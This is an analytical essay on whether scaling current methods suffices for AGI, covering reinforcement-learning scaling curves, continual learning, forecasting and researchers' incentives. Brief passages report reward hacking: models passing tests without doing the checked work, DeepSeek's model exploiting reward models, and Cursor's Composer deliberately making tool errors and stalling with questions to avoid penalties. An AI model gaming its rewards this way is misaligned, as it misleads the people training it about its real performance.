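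Ord suspects that the shortage leads to a lack of breadth. Pretraining on the whole internet improved models at thousands of things nobody had planned, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills developers choose to train. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to produce broader abilities as laboratories add more kinds of task. The models of late 2026 have wide abilities, but their pretraining also improved sharply that year, so it is unclear how much of that breadth came from reinforcement learning.

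### How the gains grow with compute

Until late 2025, reinforcement learning had nothing like the scaling laws for pretraining. Khatri's team spent over 400,000 hours of processor time looking for one, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They found that the share of unseen problems that a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

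$R_0$ is the share of problems solved at the start, and $R_C$ is the share solved after compute *C*. *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the share starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60, *B* is 1 and $C_{mid}$ is 10,000 hours. The share is then 40 per cent after 10,000 hours, 56 after 100,000 and just under 60 after a million.

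The team fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. This supports Amodei's statement that reinforcement learning scales as predictably as pretraining. But the S-shaped curve is less encouraging than the log-linear growth he described, which matches only the middle of the curve, before progress levels off.

The ceiling can be raised, however. Calculating the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, so some of the apparent limit on learning from reward is due to engineering. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, so reinforcement learning can achieve more when it starts from a bigger pretrained model. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, so their ceilings don't apply to a laboratory that keeps adding new problems.

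In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns from more compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's score on AIME problems from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, so the full rise from 20 to 80 would need a 10,000-fold increase. He estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

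Companies could make such increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 per cent to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In October, Ord concluded that gains requiring little extra compute were nearly over.

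Epoch AI replied that he had read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as ordinary GRPO. Longer reasoning is expensive, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

The industry analysts SemiAnalysis report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from what the company did after pretraining, which is some evidence of what reinforcement learning achieved while it was cheap to run. It is less clear whether Ord was right about what came next. The time horizons METR measures grew faster in 2026 than before, but OpenAI had also resumed rapid progress in pretraining, and no leading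 laboratory has published the curves that would separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning.

### Tasks without an automatic check

All these results depend on a program that can check whether the model succeeded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the main areas where such a program exists. Even in code, a model may write a program that passes the tests without doing what the tests were meant to check.

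Some skill carries over to subjects the model wasn't rewarded for. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for mathematics, programming and logic, and the model also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But those questions, like the rewarded tasks, have definite answers. The model was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

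To produce the finished R1, DeepSeek used reward models for tasks without checkable answers. A reward model is a network that learns from examples to predict which response people would prefer. The one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek's own language model choosing the better one in each pair. Reward models can grade almost any task, but their grades are estimates, and a language model trained on those grades will find responses that score too highly. DeepSeek therefore did not use reward models for reasoning tasks, and it used them for other tasks only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

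A stronger language model can help by being a better grader. But people often can't agree on what grade a business strategy or a research programme deserves. METR's tests are consistent with this, since none of the models designed an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful.

Silver and Sutton would replace the grader with real consequences, such as whether a user's health improves. That solves the problem of a mistaken grader but worsens the shortage of information. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in an afternoon, but each attempt at a project that takes a month to succeed or fail provides one bit. A company also can't rerun that month to see what would have happened if the model had chosen differently.

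## Do current systems lack the ability to keep learning?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because developers stop adjusting the models' weights (their parameters) before release. A person, by contrast, usually learns a lot from a month on one project, even if it fails. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck".

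### Weights and notes

On her first day, a new employee at an accounting firm has to ask where the files are and who approves payments. After six months, her brain has changed so that she knows which clients send their figures late, can tell when an invoice looks wrong, and has habits she might struggle to explain.

A language model in the same job has the same weights on its last day as on its first. Whatever it learns about the firm has to fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. When a conversation ends, the model keeps nothing from it unless another program saves notes for it to read next time. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by the AI news site Transformer, compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

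Notes work better for facts, such as who approves payments, than for skills, since someone who has read an excellent description of swimming still has to learn to swim. A full record of the work may also not fit in the context window. If the job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to nearly 4 million tokens. In January 2026 several companies offered context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, so a model with one of these would have to rely on summaries.

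In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that if models were like people on a server, companies would find them easier to take on than human staff, because a model can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He thought companies were slow to use them because the models lacked necessary abilities.

The obvious solution is to keep training the model while it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed over 35 years ago. A network stores many things in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite what it already knew. The human brain partly avoids this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly. To limit forgetting, developers can mix old examples with the new ones, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The extra weights work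 well for small changes but can't hold a very different set of skills.

### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that a language model can't acquire continual learning by imitating people who have it. By his demanding definition, the system needs a rule that permanently changes its weights, and it must be able to keep building new ideas on earlier ones and work out things nobody has shown it. AlphaZero met this standard during training, and so does a teenager who becomes a leading expert 20 years later.

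Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout. It starts by playing at random and adjusts its weights as it learns which moves earn points. Suppose someone records a million steps of its training, trains a transformer to predict the program's next move at every stage, and then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer might imitate the program very well at any stage in the recording. Byrnes asks whether it would also keep improving after the recording ends, as the original program would.

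An ideal imitator would keep improving like the original, because it would consider every possible computer program as an explanation for the recording and eventually settle on the learning program itself. No real computer can consider every program. A transformer can only learn to do what is possible for a transformer with fixed weights. To keep improving like the original, it would have to reproduce, in its temporary internal activity, the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, and anyone who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

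The same applies to imitating people. A model can write like someone who knows no category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics) or like someone who has studied it for a month. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between well enough to spend years developing a field that nobody has written about. Branwen thought that GPT-3, by training on text that contains many small tasks, had picked up a general method of learning. Byrnes accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning this way, but not the enormous number that expertise requires.

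Byrnes says the argument doesn't show that language models are unintelligent or that they can never become superintelligent. It also leaves open whether developers could add a real continual learning method after pretraining, although he doubts they could.

### Can a model learn from its own notes?

Several readers objected that a model doesn't have to do all its learning inside the network, because it can also learn from what it writes. It can leave itself a note about where a certain kind of bug usually comes from, or reason at length, with each conclusion building on the last.

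Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that the books don't answer directly. A person with the same books would succeed after weeks or months, because her brain would change as she read.

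Byrnes's reason is the design of transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and information from earlier tokens can only move up through the layers. When the model starts on a new token, its first layers can't use anything that its last layers worked out about the textbook, except what the model wrote down. A reader has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication before they can understand eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks this takes more steps than one pass through the layers allows, and that the model's own notes don't help because it can't understand them either.

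One reader answered that a good enough note could solve this problem. The last layers might work out what a matrix is and describe it in words that the first layers can quickly interpret. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit it and to look for better ones when it is confused. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this. He also doubted that AI would need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because most of the necessary concepts already exist.

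Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement is about how much a model can understand in one pass. Anthropic's 3-SAT result is some evidence for the optimists. If the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as they normally do, 14 million tokens of its own writing were enough for it to make a major discovery. But people had been writing about the problem for decades, so Byrnes could say that the model's weights already contained the concepts it needed.

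Another reader suggested that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a frozen network doing eight hours of expert programming in unfamiliar software. Byrnes replied that a system that has already seen billions of lines of code can do this without any real learning. He may be right, but that reply makes his view hard to test, because he could say the same about any task a model completes.

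Byrnes did propose a clear test for small systems. Researchers have trained transformers on recordings of other programs learning, and some say the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects they only learned the good strategies that appear late in the recordings. To find out, researchers could cut off the recording before the original program masters a game, then see whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything it was shown. A reader who had offered one such paper as a counterexample agreed, after checking, that he had misread its main chart. Another reader had real success, though on a tiny problem, with a small network that imitated a method for choosing between slot machines. The network's training examples were 50 steps long, and it continued to learn until step 100.

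Retraining in a loop is a more practical answer. A model could work from notes for a few months, and developers could then use its successes to train the next version. Byrnes accepts that this would count as continual learning, because the training code would change the weights. He doubts that a group of language models could develop new concepts this way without human help, but he gives little reason for this and says that time will tell. If the loop works, his argument about imitation may have little practical importance even if it is correct.

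### How much people learn from little data

A system could keep learning throughout its life and still learn very slowly. Few employers would keep an assistant that needed a thousand corrections to change a habit.

Current models need far more data to learn than people do, at least in pretraining. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

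Amodei replies that evolution did some of the child's learning in advance. But evolution had to pass on the results through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs, or around 0.8 gigabytes at 2 bits each. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual 2 bytes each. The genome is therefore much too small to contain anything like the knowledge in a pretrained network, but it could contain some instincts and a very good method of learning. If so, evolution explains why children need less data, but this explanation also suggests that researchers have yet to find a comparably good method.

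Others reply that children learn from their senses as well as from words. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about twice as much visual data as there was text in Llama 3's training set. A child who hears the word "cup" has usually seen and held many cups, so comparing word counts is rather unfair to models. But this sensory data doesn't explain how an adult can learn category theory from one book, because reading it adds no visual data beyond the pages themselves.

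The fairest comparison with that adult is a model that has finished pretraining and then has to learn something new. This comparison also matters most to an employer, and researchers began to measure this kind of learning more carefully in 2026.

### Continual learning in 2026

Some people at Anthropic had expected rapid progress. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

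There were many methods for continual learning. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) includes one called self-distillation, which moves knowledge from a model's context into its weights. Developers show the model an example of how to do a task and record the probabilities it gives to possible answers. They then train the same model to give similar probabilities without the example. For instance, if a model chooses the right tool 70 per cent of the time with an example and 10 per cent without one, training raises the 10 per cent towards 70. Because the model learns from a version of itself, its other behaviour should change relatively little.

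Google researchers proposed changing the network instead. Their Nested Learning method, loosely inspired by the brain, gives a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests how much leading models improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have confusing names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers what the names mean can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, some names change, so the agent also has to discard old knowledge.

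The team ran each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question, and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where *r* is the average score and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible one. An agent that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25 per cent.

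Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest gain across the six tasks, 25.4 per cent, with its full history in the context window. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept a notepad. A more elaborate memory system, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6 per cent and cost the most to run. The agents often stuck to mistaken early beliefs even when feedback contradicted them.

Models can learn something useful from their context, so the claim that they learn nothing after training is too strong. The 25 per cent figure may slightly understate how well they learn, since even a perfect learner would need some queries to find out what the names mean. But the models had a lot of room to improve, and special memory software didn't help them.

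None of those agents changed its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, some of which do, mostly on the small model Qwen3-8B:

| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject (tool use, then finance, then biology) | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three | A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved quickly on finance, then lost nearly all the gain |
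| Facts on Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning with GRPO gained up to 6.2 points on changed facts | With self-distillation, the score on *unchanged* facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| The stock market, predicted from annual reports | Self-distillation reached about 62 per cent accuracy on later years | GRPO got worse, because the rewards were mostly noise |
| An email program, altered by the agent's own actions | A written playbook and training on successful examples both helped | Almost every chain of ten tasks still failed |

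No method did well at everything. Self-distillation protected old skills but was bad at replacing old facts, and an employee has to do both. Larger models might give different results, especially if they reason before answering.

At least one company already updates a commercial model's weights from its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor does this with its model Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and checks the new version for regressions. It can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

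Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. The company had been discarding attempts in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. The company noticed both behaviours and changed the rewards.

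Composer meets part of Byrnes's standard, since its weights change as a result of its work. But it learns in small steps from all its users at once, so it gradually improves at the work in general rather than getting to know one firm as an employee would. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

Judging by the public evidence, Douglas's forecast had not come true by early December. Researchers had useful methods, but they had not shown a general model that could learn a job over months, as a person does, without forgetting other things. Amodei's milder statement is harder to judge. Companies also have a reason to keep weights frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that companies test a model's safety before release, and a model that keeps changing may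 stop behaving as it did in the tests.

Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, thinks researchers are too fascinated by the problem, because "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. METR's measurements give this view some support, since the longest time horizon reached 27 hours in 2026 even though leading models' weights normally didn't change during use. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, 37 times as long. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach that length in about a year and a half.

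However, METR's tasks mostly come with the instructions and information needed to do them. Completing a 1,000-hour task of that kind would be very impressive, but it wouldn't require the model to learn how a particular firm works. Better tests would look like the database task and last for months.

### If an idea is missing, is AGI far away?

Suppose Byrnes is right and AGI needs a new learning algorithm. Many people would conclude that it must be decades away. Scott Alexander disputes this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), published in May. He lists the main discoveries that led to current language models:

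- neural networks (1950s)
- networks with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer (2017)
- chatbots trained on human feedback (2022)
- reasoning before answering (2024)

Alexander compares the list to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off. He expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. On that view, the missing idea is about as important as the transformer, or at most as important as deep learning.

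He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If *T* years have passed since the last discovery of a certain size, one common version of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than *y* further years as

$$P(\text{wait} > y) = \frac{T}{T+y}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For deep learning, the corresponding periods are 16 years and about five. These figures match Alexander's estimates. He adds that progress may be faster, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI itself should speed up the work once it can contribute.

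A new method might also spread quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If language models stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume.

Reasoning models are a good precedent for that last point. In late 2024, reports of disappointing results from pretraining appeared just as OpenAI was releasing a method that soon produced large gains.

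The best reply to Alexander is that his own formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer will arrive for 27 years, and a 25 per cent chance that nothing as important as deep learning will arrive for 48 years. His argument shows that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new paradigm, but not that it will. It therefore only weakly supports his advice to forecast progress by extending current trends.

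The result also depends on how far back the path to AGI would branch off from current research. Someone who thinks researchers went wrong with multilayer networks in 1967 would have to wait about 20 years for a 25 per cent chance of a discovery on that scale. The formula estimates when the next big discovery will come, but that discovery may not be the one AGI needs. LeCun, who wants AI based on world models, expects to need several breakthroughs. If AGI required two, and each independently had a 25 per cent chance of arriving within five years, the chance of having both by then would be about 6 per cent.

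Researchers working on continual learning have been trying to overcome catastrophic forgetting for over 35 years, which is a reason to doubt that the laboratories could find a replacement in a few months. Alexander could answer that neural networks also disappointed people for decades, until computers became fast enough to train large ones, and that hardly anyone has tried ideas for continual learning at the scale of a leading model. According to Transformer, the models that Google's researchers built with Nested Learning had at most 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2.

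## Who believed the claims, and what was at stake for them

Alexander and Byrnes both take seriously the possibility that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. Most researchers surveyed on the subject at least doubted that larger versions of existing methods would be enough.

### What the surveys asked

A few months before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with language. One statement in the survey was a strong form of the scale claim, that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Only 17 per cent agreed, even weakly, but respondents guessed on average that 47 per cent of their colleagues would. This was the survey's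 largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

The statement was worded so strongly that someone who expected scale to solve nine out of ten important problems should have disagreed with it. It was also about language, not general intelligence. In the same survey, 57 per cent called recent large-scale models a significant step towards AGI. People who rejected the statement did not all side with Marcus. Half the respondents thought some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, so about a third of respondents must have rejected the statement without holding that view.

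Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers who had published enough to qualify responded, or about 5 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities, 58 per cent were in the United States, and 37 per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter. These biases might have shifted the 17 per cent figure by quite a lot, but the true figure would have to be nearly three times as high to match what respondents guessed.

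The most quoted survey is AAAI (2025), for which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed 475 people as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a verdict on large language models, but the question covered every current approach. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether that included reasoning models, which were only a few months old.

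AAAI describes who responded but not how many people it invited. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only about 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76 per cent may represent far fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Two-thirds of all respondents were academics, a fifth were students and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. A survey of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have produced different answers.

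The main surveys of 2026 asked when AGI would arrive, not whether scale would be enough to reach it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it to be in 2050. Someone could give that date because they think scaling works slowly or because they expect a breakthrough in 2045.

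Forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the same survey asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the even-chance date was 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

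Experts have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one recent set of the problems. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI a 30 per cent chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. Experts can misjudge speed and still be right that an idea is missing, but their record is a reason not to treat a majority of 76 per cent as strong evidence.

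### Did anyone believe in scale alone?

If so few researchers held the view, critics may have been attacking something almost nobody believed. In his December 2025 essay, Marcus called it "the dominant view for the last half decade" but also mentioned the many academics "who never believed in scaling in the first place". Both can be true if the view dominated investment rather than opinion among researchers.

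In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) examined "scale is all you need" as one of five common claims about language models. They said in a footnote that they were not accusing the whole field of believing it, but they argued that researchers gave scale too much of the credit. Between 2018 and 2022, for example, the largest well-known models grew about 1,500-fold in parameters, but their training data also grew over 200-fold, so nobody could say which had helped more.

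Rogers and Luccioni also questioned whether more data should count simply as more scale. When a model does badly at something, its developers often collect or write examples of it. Rogers and Luccioni consider this a way of adding human knowledge by hand, which Sutton had advised against. This is a good objection to crediting scale alone, but it is weaker against automatically checked practice, where a model produces most of its own examples.

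People have also made the claim look simpler by quoting it selectively. Liao and colleagues, who argue for systems of cooperating agents, list "monolithic scaling is enough" as an opposing view and support it with a sentence from the Gato paper, but leave out its condition that engineers keep broadening the training data. Marcus recalled in 2025 that almost the entire elite of deep learning had attacked his 2022 essay on scaling, and he named LeCun among them. LeCun had defended deep learning by joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls, but he has long denied that larger language models will be enough.

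Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is harder to place because he has made statements on both sides. At the Cambridge Union in November 2023, he said "we need another breakthrough" and doubted that pushing language models further would lead to AGI. In a February 2025 essay, "Three Observations", he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Amodei described the same log-linear pattern for reinforcement learning, but Altman applied it to intelligence as a whole. Altman said that the gains were predictable and that companies could apparently get them at any level of spending.

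Marcus wrote that Altman "bet the entire company on this notion". That is fair if the notion is that more spending reliably brings improvement. But OpenAI was not betting on pretraining alone. The resources Altman described included test-time compute, and by then the company had released o1.

Few people, if any, seem to have thought that a larger GPT-3, with no other change, would become an AGI. Even De Freitas, who wrote the best-known slogan for the view, listed several research problems in the same post. But the view that no *fundamentally* new idea is needed had powerful supporters, and critics were right to take it seriously.

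### Who gains from each answer

The scale claim is convenient for anyone raising money because it implies that money can buy progress. An investor can't easily judge whether a laboratory will have a brilliant idea, but can understand that ten times as many chips should produce a better model. In "Three Observations", Altman argued that the economic value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Fortune (2025) noted that forecasts like his help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy.

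Chipmakers benefit even more from the broad version of the claim than from the narrow one. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in Las Vegas that there were now three scaling laws, for pretraining, post-training and test-time compute. Nvidia's customers need more chips for all three.

Academics have reasons to hope that scale is not enough. Rogers and Luccioni cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, far more than a university laboratory could spend. A professor with a few dozen chips can contribute little if progress depends on training runs of that size, but may contribute more if it depends on new ideas. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 82 per cent of academics thought private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent of respondents in industry.

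Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found the same split when they interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than laboratory staff that AI would soon cause explosive growth in its own abilities. Laboratory staff may be biased by their shares and salaries, or they may know more because they use unreleased models. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at the laboratories.

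Critics have careers to protect too. Marcus has written books on AI's failings and founded a machine learning company, which he sold to Uber. At the end of his essay declaring "scale is all you need" dead, he invited readers to join over 90,000 newsletter subscribers. But he says his campaign against scaling nearly ended his career, so he is unlikely to have taken it up as an easy way to succeed.

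LeCun now has a company whose prospects improve if investors lose faith in language models. In TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026), he predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to raise prices and cut costs, or "there's going to be a big bubble explosion". But he was already saying that larger language models would not reach human-level AI when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them, so his current interests don't explain why he held the view then.

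Investors have put a lot of money into doubts about the main approach:

| Company | Main bet | Funding announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | New research into how models generalise | $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment |
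| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5.1 billion |

None of the three had released a product when it raised this money. The total, a little over $5 billion, shows that a famous researcher can profit from saying that something is missing. It is about a hundredth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for the Stargate data centres in January 2025.

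Some of these investors don't need to decide who is right. Nvidia backed both Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, and it will sell chips whichever approach succeeds. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, invested in Ineffable together with the British Business Bank, and offers the companies it backs visas and time on the country's largest AI supercomputers. One of its stated reasons is to keep leading AI companies in Britain, which would benefit the government even if reward turned out not to be enough.

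A desire for money also doesn't explain some of what laboratory staff say. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it. Pachocki and Kaplan, who had published their companies' loss curves, both signed. A cynic might say such warnings advertise the products' power. AAAI mentions this suspicion but reasonably questions whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity.

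### How a forecast can help itself come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. The industry came to treat this prediction, known as Moore's law, as a timetable. A company that makes equipment for printing circuits has to start designing a machine years before a chipmaker can use it. If everyone expects chips of a certain density in five years, the equipment maker has a reason to start now, and the chipmaker has a reason to be ready because its rivals will be. From the 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each kind of supplier had to achieve and when.

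Supporters and critics of scaling often compare AI scaling laws to Moore's law. In late 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that scaling laws, like Moore's law, were observations and not physical laws, and that some scepticism was healthy. Marcus had made the same comparison in 2022.

Belief in scaling affects how much compute a laboratory can buy. Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that compute grows almost fourfold a year while spending keeps rising, but only 1.5-fold if spending stays level and chips get cheaper. Over three years, compute would grow about 64-fold with rising spending and 3.4-fold with level spending. If the reducible part of the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it would fall by 47 per cent with rising spending and 17 per cent with level spending. Optimistic investors would therefore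 see much faster progress than pessimistic ones, even though the scaling law is the same.

Confidence in scaling can attract money, but it can't change the scaling law or guarantee that a lower loss will bring a particular ability. The trends over time that people cite, such as METR's time horizons or OpenAI's falling loss, depend partly on how much money the forecasts attracted. A chart of loss against compute would be much less affected.

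Belief can also keep rival ideas from getting a fair test. Rogers and Luccioni worry that researchers have put "most of our eggs in one basket" and are less likely to develop alternatives. If nearly all the largest training runs use similar methods, those methods will set nearly all the records, and nobody will know what a different method could have done with the same budget. The billions raised by LeCun, Silver and Sutskever may eventually pay for some of these comparisons.

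These interests don't settle who is right, since a chip salesman who says that more chips will help is biased but may still be correct. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the AAAI report, told Live Science that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". That would explain why companies kept scaling if scaling had stopped working well, as Russell thought it had. He said that gains since GPT-4 had been incremental and expensive. OpenAI's loss has since fallen much faster, so the company had a better reason to continue than not wanting to admit a mistake.

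Motives help readers decide what to check. A laboratory that is raising money has good reason to publish its most impressive charts and keep others private. OpenAI published a chart of loss by date but no matching chart by compute, and outsiders should ask for the second. A critic with a newsletter has a reason to collect a model's failures, so readers should ask how often the same model succeeds.

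### Two forecasts from 1958

Sceptics often recall earlier waves of excitement about AI. In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about 50 attempts, a computer running it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

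A perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights has strict limits. For example, it can't be set to output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. It multiplies the inputs by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so *t* can't be negative. The output must be yes when either input is on alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed many such limits in a 1969 book that helped turn researchers away from neural networks.

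Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who built programs that reasoned with symbols, made the other forecast. In 1958 they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics valued. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs. A computer did not beat the reigning chess champion in a match until 1997.

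These episodes show that experts can be badly wrong about AI when they extrapolate from an early success. But the perceptron's publicists extrapolated from a demonstration with marked cards, and Simon and Newell from a few programs, one of which proved theorems in logic. Neither had anything like a scaling law, which researchers have tested over many orders of magnitude. Today's forecasters also start from systems that already do valuable work. Their forecasts most resemble the earlier ones when they move from a measured trend to general intelligence, a step for which there is still no agreed formula.

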